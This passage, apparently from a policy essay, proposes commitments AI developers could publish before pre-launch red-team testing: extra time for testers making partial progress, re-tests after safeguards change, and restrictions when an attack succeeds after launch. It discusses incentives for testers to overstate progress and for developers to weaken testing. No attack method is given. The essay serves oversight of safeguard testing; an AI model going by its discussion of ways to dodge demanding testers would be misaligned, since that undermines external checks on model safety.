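
But Anthropic didn't say a fix must pass a re-test before launch, and the early access is for American officials, so it doesn't help AISI. The commitments are also voluntary, and Amodei himself wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

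### Commitments to make in advance

A developer can't easily judge an unfinished attack fairly in the week before a launch, when it has already booked the announcement and competitors may be about to release their own models. It would do better to publish rules before the test starts. For example:

| If this happens | The developer will |
|---|---|
| Testers make partial progress but run out of time | Give them five more working days on an unchanged version, or launch with the exposed kind of task restricted |
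| The safeguards change after the testers' last session | Let the testers who found the weakness attack the new version, with time to try variants |
| A technical fault costs testers time | Restore the lost time before launch |
| Testers finish the attack after launch | Restrict the exposed tasks within a stated number of days, and keep them restricted until a fix passes a re-test |
| The attack is still unfinished 30 days after launch | Publish a status report, even if nobody has made progress |

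Five days is a guess, but Trajectory Labs needed that long to adapt its attack to Fable 5's launch configuration. If a quarter of tests triggered the extension, the average launch would slip by a little over one working day. Most of the delays would probably affect the most capable models, where they cost the most. Still, developers can change their schedules when they want to. Stanton reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work.

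Progress made at any point in the window should qualify testers for the extension if the attack is unfinished when time runs out. If only progress in the final days counted, testers who found something on Monday would have a reason to wait until Thursday to report it, and the developer would lose three days it could have spent on a fix.

Testers might also exaggerate their progress to get more time, especially if the developer pays them by the day. The testers and developer can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on a threshold for an extension, such as completing two unrelated long tasks, and having someone outside both organizations decide disputed cases. The testers should also record their results at the original deadline. Because the extension depends on those results, combining the hours before and after the deadline would bias any estimate of how hard the attack is.

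Developers could respond to these rules by inviting weaker testers or giving testers less useful access. The threat of government action makes this more tempting, since Anthropic lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks over a much narrower finding than AISI's. Officials could help by stating in advance that partial progress will normally lead to more testing or temporary restrictions rather than a recall. Developers could also commit to reporting who tested each major release and for how many hours, so that customers would notice if a demanding institute was no longer listed.
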